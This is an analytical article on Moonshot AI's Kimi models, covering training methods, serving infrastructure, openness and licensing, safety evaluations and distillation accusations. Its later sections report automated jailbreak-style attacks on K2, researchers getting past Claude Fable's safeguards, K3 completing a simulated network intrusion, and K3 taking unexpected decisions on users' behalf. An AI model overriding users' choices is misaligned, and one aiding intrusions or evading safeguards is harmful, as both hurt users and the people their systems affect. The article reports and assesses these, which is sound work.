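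MuonClip combines Muon, the two changes from the Moonlight work and QK-Clip. K2's attention scores rose to QK-Clip's limit of 100 early on, then fell back into a normal range after about 30% of the training steps. K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, and the published loss curve is unsmoothed. This is strong evidence that MuonClip is stable at a trillion parameters, but it doesn't show that Muon still halves the compute needed for training at that scale, since that estimate came from much smaller models.

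In the November 2025 Reddit session, the Kimi team was asked about the risk of using Muon, an optimizer that other companies had not tried at this size. A team member said Muon had passed the scaling ladder, while dozens of other optimizers and architectures had not. Moonshot's papers describe few of these failures, so they make its choices look more inspired than they probably were.

K2's contributor list is alphabetical, so it doesn't show who came up with QK-Clip. It includes Zhou, Wu, Zhang Yutao, Su, Xu, He and Yang, as well as a Zhang Yutong, and ends with an entry for the model itself, "Kimi K2".

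### Teaching K2 to use tools

Moonshot wanted K2 to work as an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Ordinary text contains few examples of this, so the team generated them. It collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and had language models invent over 20,000 more, in fields from financial trading to robot control. It then created thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools, and wrote tasks for them with explicit success criteria. Language models played the users, and a simulator returned the results of tool calls, including occasional failures. Another model judged each session by the criteria, and the team kept only the successful ones as training data.

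Bai and colleagues acknowledge that simulated tools can behave unrealistically, so for programming they used real environments that ran the code and its tests. More than 10,000 of these environments could run at once.

K2 then went through joint reinforcement learning, which mixed tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics and code, with tasks whose answers can't, such as creative writing. For creative writing and similar tasks, K2 compared pairs of its own answers against written criteria and rewarded the better one. A model that grades itself may learn to favour whatever it already tends to score highly, so the team kept retraining K2 as a judge on the checkable tasks. This helps only if skill at judging mathematics carries over to judging prose, which is far from obvious. Reinforcement learning also tends to make answers longer, so the team set a token limit for each type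 of task and penalised answers that exceeded it.

K2 fixed 65.8% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each, compared with 38.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 72.5% for Claude Opus 4. On Tau2-Bench, which tests tool use in customer service, K2 scored 66.1 and Opus 4 scored 67.6. None of the models used extended reasoning.

### K2 Thinking, K2.5 and agents in parallel

K2 Thinking added that reasoning and could alternate it with tool calls for hundreds of steps, for example by running a search, reasoning about the result and searching again.

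Press reports put its training cost at $4.6 million. The Kimi team replied in the November Reddit session that this was not an official number, and that the cost is hard to state because much of it goes on research and experiments. A rough calculation suggests that $4.6 million is plausible for the chip time of one main training run, but far too low for the whole project. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, or 3 × 10²⁴ operations for K2's 15.5 trillion tokens. On the Nvidia H800 chips that Moonshot used, running at 40% of their top speed and rented at $2 an hour, that would cost a little over $4 million.

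An agent that works one step at a time takes longer as the task grows. *Kimi K2.5* describes a model that can divide a task and start several subagents to work on the parts at the same time. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, the copy of the model that assigns the work, and kept the subagents fixed. If they all trained together, it would be hard to tell whether a wrong answer came from poor delegation or from a poor subagent.

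The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards starting subagents, since the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything itself. That reward alone would encourage it to start pointless subagents, so the second term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The last term rewards the quality of the final result. The λ factors on the first two terms fall to zero during training, after which only the final result counts.

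Moonshot also limited the number of steps on the slowest path. If the orchestrator takes one step and its three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the count is 31. Splitting the same 52 subagent steps into 18, 17 and 17 lowers the count to 19. The count doesn't measure the total amount of work, so a faster answer may still need more computation. On broad searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and raised the accuracy score from 72.8% to 79.0%.

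K2.5 also handles images and video. Moonshot's researchers found that, for a fixed total amount of text and image data, mixing in 10% images from the start worked slightly better than adding 50% near the end. Scores on text-only tests then rose after reinforcement learning on visual tasks, with MMLU-Pro going from 84.7 to 86.4. Some of that gain could have come from extra training of any kind, since the comparison is only before and after.

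In the November session, Wu was less enthusiastic about feeding text to a model as pictures of pages, which DeepSeek had tried a month earlier as a way to fit more text into fewer tokens. Wu preferred to stay in feature space, which means making the model's internal vectors more efficient whether they come from text or images. K2.5, released two months later, is consistent with that preference, since it reads text as ordinary tokens and uses a separate encoder to turn images into vectors. Its alphabetical author list includes Zhang Yutao and He, as cited in *PACE* (2026), and Zhou, as cited in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026), but doesn't link any of them, or Wu, to a particular part of the model.

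### Mooncake

Mooncake, the system that serves Kimi to its users, predates all of these models. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that answering a request involves two different jobs. Prefill, which reads the prompt, processes all of its tokens in parallel and needs a lot of computing power. Decoding, which generates the answer, produces one token at a time and is limited mainly by memory. If the same machines do both, a long prompt can delay other users' answers.

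Mooncake gives each job its own group of machines. It also keeps the keys and values from earlier prompts in ordinary memory and on disks that the graphics servers would otherwise leave mostly idle. A request goes through four steps:

1. A scheduler called Conductor picks a prefill machine and a decoding machine, and the prefill machine loads any stored keys and values that match the start of the prompt.
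2. The prefill machine computes the rest of the prompt, in chunks if it is long.
3. It sends the results to the decoding machine layer by layer while it is still working.
4. The decoding machine adds the request to its current batch and generates the answer.

Reusing stored data can avoid most of the work of processing a request's input. In one example from Kimi's traffic, two requests of 6,955 and 6,472 tokens share their first 6,144 tokens, perhaps because they concern the same document. The system then has to process only the last 328 tokens of the second request. In an hour's sample of 23,608 requests, it could have reused up to about 55% of the stored data blocks.

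Moonshot was short of chips and had to reject some requests. Rejecting a request after prefill wastes the work already done, so Mooncake tries to predict whether a decoding machine will be free and, if not, rejects the request before prefill. The first version of this policy used only the current load, which made the load swing up and down, so the team switched to forecasting load.

Mooncake handled up to 525% more work than a conventional system in some simulated cases, and 75% more requests under real workloads, while staying within its limits on delay. The real-workload tests replayed the timing and length of real requests on a stand-in model with the architecture of Llama 2 70B, so they do not directly measure Kimi's performance.

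The paper has seven authors. Qin Ruoyu, who did part of the work as a Moonshot intern, and Li Zheming contributed equally as first authors. He Weiran is third. Xu is last and is a corresponding author alongside Zhang Mingxing of Tsinghua, which suggests that Xu led Moonshot's side. None of Moonshot's founders is an author; the Wu listed is Wu Yongwei, also of Tsinghua. He Weiran and Xu are again third and last in the version for a 2025 conference on storage systems, as cited in *Beyond the Buzz* (2025).

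Mooncake still affects K3's price. According to Moonshot's launch announcement, over 90% of input in coding work comes from the cache, and customers pay $0.30 per million cached tokens instead of $3. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) made reusing the cache harder because its running table blends all the earlier tokens together, so a system can't simply cut the table off where two prompts diverge. Moonshot wrote new caching software to handle this.

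### K3's training and its standing at release

K3 uses 1 in 56 of its experts for each token, compared with 1 in 48 for K2. The K2 experiments had shown diminishing returns from sparser designs. A ratio of 1 in 48 needed 1.69 times less computation than 1 in 8 to reach the same loss, but only 1.15 times less than 1 in 32. The extra sparsity therefore probably explains little of K3's improvement. Having so many experts also makes it harder to keep them all in use, so K3 has a new method that assigns work according to the distribution of the router's scores.

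Per-Head Muon changes the optimizer again by treating each attention head separately, as QK-Clip already did when it shrank weights. Standard Muon orthogonalises the weights of all the heads in a layer as one matrix, so the update for one head depends on the others. K3 also extends k1.5's approach to long attempts. According to *Kimi K3*, agents trained on contexts of up to a million tokens, and the system saved their unfinished attempts and the state of the computers they were using.

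*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2 measures improvement for a given amount of computation. Taken literally, this means K3's methods would need about 40% of the computation to match K2. Training K3 itself took no less computation per token, because it has more than three times as many active parameters as K2. Moonshot has not broken the gain down by method or by person. Late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics chips.

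Moonshot acknowledged at launch that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience", but said it beat every other model in its tests. The technology site i-SCOOP reports that K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 but level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it did not beat every other model there. Some of Moonshot's comparisons are also uneven. On SWE Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, Fable 5 fell back to another model in 35% of tasks, which may have lowered its score. Moonshot also warned that K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, which it attributed to the model's training on long, difficult tasks.

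## What they have said about AGI, openness and safety

### The two Reddit sessions

Moonshot's founders held their two Reddit "ask me anything" sessions on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run language models on their own machines. The first followed the release of K2 Thinking in November 2025, and the second came two days after the release of K2.5 in January 2026. AI-Radar gives the January session's hours as 8 to 11 a.m. Pacific time (midnight to 3 a.m. in Beijing).

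Many of the answers are not attributed to a named person. Kimi's recap of the first session credits every answer to "Kimi Team", and *Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms*, Nuñez's report on the second, mostly quotes "a co-host". The Chinese headlines that Tech Buzz China lists do name Yang, Zhou and Wu as the people who answered in November, and one about the January session refers to three co-founders.

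The January accounts were zxytim, ppwwyyxx and ComfortableAsk4494. The first is probably Zhou, and the second is probably Wu Yuxin, whose initials appear in the name, each doubled. If so, ComfortableAsk4494 is probably Yang, by elimination. None of these matches is confirmed. The headlines mention neither Zhang Yutao nor Su, so the sessions are weak evidence of what those two think.

Tech Buzz China credits Zhou with predicting that K3 would be "much, if not 10x, better than K2.5", and Nuñez quotes the same English words from a co-host, so that wording is reliable. The wording of Zhou's best-known remark, on openness, is less certain. Tech Buzz China's English version spells out "AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)" where the Chinese version has a gloss in brackets, which few people would add on a technical forum. The English is therefore probably a translation back from Chinese, and Zhou's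 original words may have been slightly different.

### AGI with less computing power

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The answers that Nuñez and Tech Buzz China quote don't define the term and are mostly about how a company with few chips could achieve AGI.

In January, someone asked about the gap in computing power between Moonshot and the American laboratories. "The gap is not closing I would say," a co-host replied, adding that nobody yet knows how much AGI will need. Another said that "innovation loves constraints". If AGI turns out to need less computing power than the richest laboratories have, the gap matters less than it seems. Moonshot's main efficiency methods, including Kimi Delta Attention and MuonClip, help it do more with the computing power it has. But Moonshot publishes them, so they close the gap only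 if better-equipped rivals are slow to copy them.

The shortage affects what Moonshot can sell as well as what it can train. The team said in November that it had built a model with a million-token context but that the model was too expensive to serve. K3 offered that context length eight months later.

Another user asked whether scaling had hit a wall. The team answered that good data is growing more slowly than available computing power, so training on internet text will bring smaller gains. It expected progress to come from groups of agents working in parallel and from more reinforcement learning. A co-host thought a future model would probably learn "with less or even zero human priors". Human priors are what people supply in advance, such as worked examples or a prescribed method for solving a problem.

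K2.5 is a small example of this. Its developers wanted it to use tools on images, for instance to count objects. According to *Kimi K2.5*, fine-tuning on text alone prepared the model for this better than adding visual examples designed by people. The developers suggest they may have lacked good visual examples, so the result is weak evidence against human examples in general. The text also involved human annotation, so K2.5 is far from zero human priors.

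US export controls have since tightened. A rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres outside China. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to that computing power entirely. This is consistent with the gaps of about six months between K2, K2.5 and K3. The estimate also suggests that constraints slow development, whether or not they encourage innovation.

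### Openness and the licences

Zhou argues for openness by saying that the pursuit of AGI "should bring unity, not division", in Tech Buzz China's English translation. He doesn't explain the reasoning, but he probably means that a technology this important would divide people if a few companies or one country controlled it, and that publishing the weights lets everyone else study it and build on it. *Kimi K2.5* gives a more practical reason, which is to speed up the wider community's progress towards "General Agentic Intelligence".

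Moonshot has not always acted on this view. It kept the weights of k1.5 private in January 2025, ten months before Zhou's remark. He and his colleagues may have changed their minds in between, but DeepSeek's success with open models that January also gave Moonshot a strong commercial reason to release its own weights.

K2 uses the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, with one added condition. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2", according to the clause quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Willison notes that K2.5 has a similar modified MIT licence. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* suggests that the clause may be a response to American companies using Chinese models without saying so.

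In March 2026, reports emerged that the coding company Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on K2.5. In a reply that Willison reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and called this "the open model ecosystem we love to support". It added that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. Moonshot was evidently happy for another company to train its model further and sell the result, at least under a commercial agreement.

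K3's terms are stricter. Businesses that host the model for others and have revenue above $20 million need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Few people can run K3 themselves, because its files take up 1.56 terabytes and Moonshot recommended at least 64 AI chips in its launch announcement. Most people will use it through a hosting company, so this requirement could limit its spread more than it would a smaller model's.

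Several users in the January audience had already asked for smaller models, of 8 to 70 billion parameters, that would fit on their own hardware. The team said it had heard the requests, but when asked about a 100-billion-parameter model, it suggested one of 200 or 300 billion, which would still need several graphics cards or heavy compression.

Open weights also make business sense for Moonshot. An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that wide adoption spreads a company's influence even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access to its own service. This explanation fits the facts at least as well as Zhou's, since it also explains the tighter licence terms for large hosts, which compete with Moonshot for paying customers. But Moonshot could have both motives, and nothing in the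 licences shows that Zhou was insincere.

Releasing a model openly does not guarantee that people will use it widely. A month after K2 Thinking came out, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that people had downloaded it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face only a tenth as often as DeepSeek's R1 over the same period.

China's government may also limit what Moonshot can release. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, published in October. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases, which should cover K3. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. If the final rules keep that provision, publishing the weights of a future Kimi model could depend partly on Beijing, regardless of the founders' views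 on unity.

### When would Moonshot close a model?

In one of the sessions, a team member half-joked that Moonshot might close a model if it became more dangerous. The answer is weak evidence of Moonshot's position, since the founders often joked in these sessions. In November, Zhou answered one question by saying that only "Sam" knew, presumably Sam Altman of OpenAI. Still, the team member was conceding that some models could be too dangerous to release. That is in tension with an argument for openness based on AGI itself, because models are likely to become more dangerous as they get closer to AGI.

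The remark doesn't specify what "dangerous" means. It could refer to what the model enables people to do, such as breaking into computer networks, to how much it adds to what they can already do with other systems, or to the model behaving in ways its developers can't control. Each would need a different test, and someone would have to decide what result was bad enough to stop a release. In K3's launch announcement, Moonshot promises the weights by a fixed date and mentions no such test or threshold.

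The timing matters because a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. If a company finds a problem in a model that it serves only from its own machines, it can change the safeguards, block users or withdraw the model. If it has already released the weights, keeping its next model closed won't fix the problem. Moonshot would therefore have to test a model before releasing it, including what it can do with its safeguards removed. CAISI warns in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, that users who host an open model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust.

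Moonshot's release schedule leaves time for such a test. It sold access to K3 for about 11 days before publishing the weights, and Willison notes that it promised the K3.1 Pro weights by 4 November, 12 days after launch. But both times it announced the deadline on launch day, when outsiders had hardly begun their own tests. The delay would work better as a safety check if publishing the weights depended on the test results.

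There is a good case for releasing the weights anyway. Jack Clark (2026) expects in *Import AI 465* that K3's release will set off a boom in entrepreneurship and give whoever can run the model a source of AI that no other company controls. This is a notable concession, because Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot. He also warns of "unknown unknowns" from spreading powerful AI that nobody can control. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* argues for restrictions but acknowledges that users can inspect open models, adapt them and run them entirely on American hardware.

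Keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee safety either. Fortune reports that Amazon researchers got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable and reached the hacking abilities of Mythos, the more restricted model underneath. The US government responded with temporary export controls on both. If determined people can get dangerous help from closed models, a weaker open model adds less risk than it first appears. How much less depends on how far behind the closed models it is, so independent tests of K3 are important.

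### What the safety tests found

In 2025, Moonshot tested whether K2 refused harmful requests on topics such as crime, privacy and security, and compared it with two DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen3. K2 passed every test in which someone simply asked for help with a crime. When an automated attacker kept revising its requests, K2 passed 58% of the crime tests, compared with 53% for Qwen3 and 21% for DeepSeek-V3. In security tests with the same kind of attacker, K2 passed 44%, compared with 78% for Qwen3.

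These samples were small. The security percentages correspond to 41 prompts, so K2's true rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower. Moonshot also set aside some tests involving tools as less relevant to a basic language model, although it had built K2 specifically to use tools. More importantly, the tests measured refusals, which people can train out of an open model. The tests give little idea of how much harm K2 could do once those refusals are removed.

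*Kimi K2.5* describes the values that Moonshot uses to score open-ended answers during training, such as helpfulness, readiness to respond, relevance, a suitable level of detail, the appearance of the output, and strict obedience to instructions. Avoiding harm is not among these examples, though it may be among the values not listed. The same report presents K2.5's score of 41.3 on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities in real software, as an achievement. Both defenders and attackers need this skill, so a developer that meant to keep dangerous models closed would also have to treat the score as a warning.

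CAISI tested K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time. It did only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 in hacking tests, and on one of them, Cybench, both models scored 40%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5%. CAISI also measured political censorship and found that K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in the test when it was asked in Chinese, compared with 7% in English.

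K3 was a larger advance. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a few days before the weights came out. In their test, K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got to step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this area, reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. The later steps are harder, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains, so K3 was further behind the American models than the step counts suggest.

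K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering an alarm, so a real network would usually be harder to attack. K3 did not produce the most serious kind of software exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

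K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models ran with their safeguards switched off, so the scores compare the models' full abilities, not what an ordinary user could get from them. This strengthens the argument against release, because an attacker using a closed model would first have to get past its provider, whereas K3 needs no such workaround. K3 was also clearly ahead of the best earlier open model, which undercuts the claim that releasing it added nothing new. In favor of release, K3 completed an undefended exercise one time in ten, which is far from the worst case, and companies can use it to look for their own weaknesses.

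Moonshot's hosted service adds a filter that the downloaded model lacks. Agarwal (2026) tested both versions in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, but with K3's extended reasoning on only in the hosted one. Any difference between the two could therefore come from the reasoning rather than the filter.

A different kind of risk is K3's tendency to make unexpected decisions for the user, which Moonshot calls "excessive proactiveness" in its launch announcement. This can happen when instructions are ambiguous or a small problem comes up. Moonshot advises developers who need firm limits to write them into K3's instructions. The admission is frank and the advice is useful, but it makes each developer responsible for a problem that began in training. The problem also bears on the team's hopes for learning with fewer human priors, because a model with less human guidance depends more on what its training rewards.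 K3 seems to have learned how to finish tasks better than when to leave a decision to the user.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and not itself illegal, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of "illicit" distillation, according to Fortune. In September 2026, three US security agencies made a similar accusation against six companies, including Moonshot, according to The Next Web.

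Users had raised the issue in the January session because K2.5 sometimes said it was Claude, Anthropic's model. The team did not deny this and said K2.5 usually gives its own name when it has a system prompt (instructions that come before a conversation) but otherwise falls back on patterns in its training data. Moonshot had given extra weight to recent coding material from the internet, which often mentions Claude.

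The explanation is plausible. *Kimi K2.5* confirms the increased weight on coding data. It also says the example answers for fine-tuning came from K2, K2 Thinking and other in-house models. If that list is complete, it would rule out direct copying from Claude at that stage. But what K2.5 calls itself is weak evidence either way, because training on Claude's answers could produce the same mistake, and a company that wanted to hide distillation could remove the name from the data.

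The team's other defence was that K2.5 "seems to outperform Claude on many benchmarks". Moonshot's results partly support this. K2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 60.6 to 37.0 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. On Humanity's Last Exam, which the team also cited, K2.5 led 50.2 to 43.2 with tools but trailed 30.1 to 30.8 without them. Claude also led on SWE-bench Verified, by 80.9 to 76.8. A higher score doesn't rule out distillation, because a model can learn from another's answers and then overtake it through further training.

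Suspicions of distillation have continued with K3. In *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled" and puts it about six months behind the best closed models. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's outputs contributed to K3's gains but are far from the whole explanation, and attributes many of the gains partly to the model's size.

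The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weaker hacking results. That could happen if Claude's safeguards kept detailed hacking work out of the answers Moonshot collected. It is equally possible that Moonshot trained K3 less on such tasks. The training data would help decide between these explanations, but NVIDIA's page for K3 lists the model's data sources and collection methods as undisclosed.
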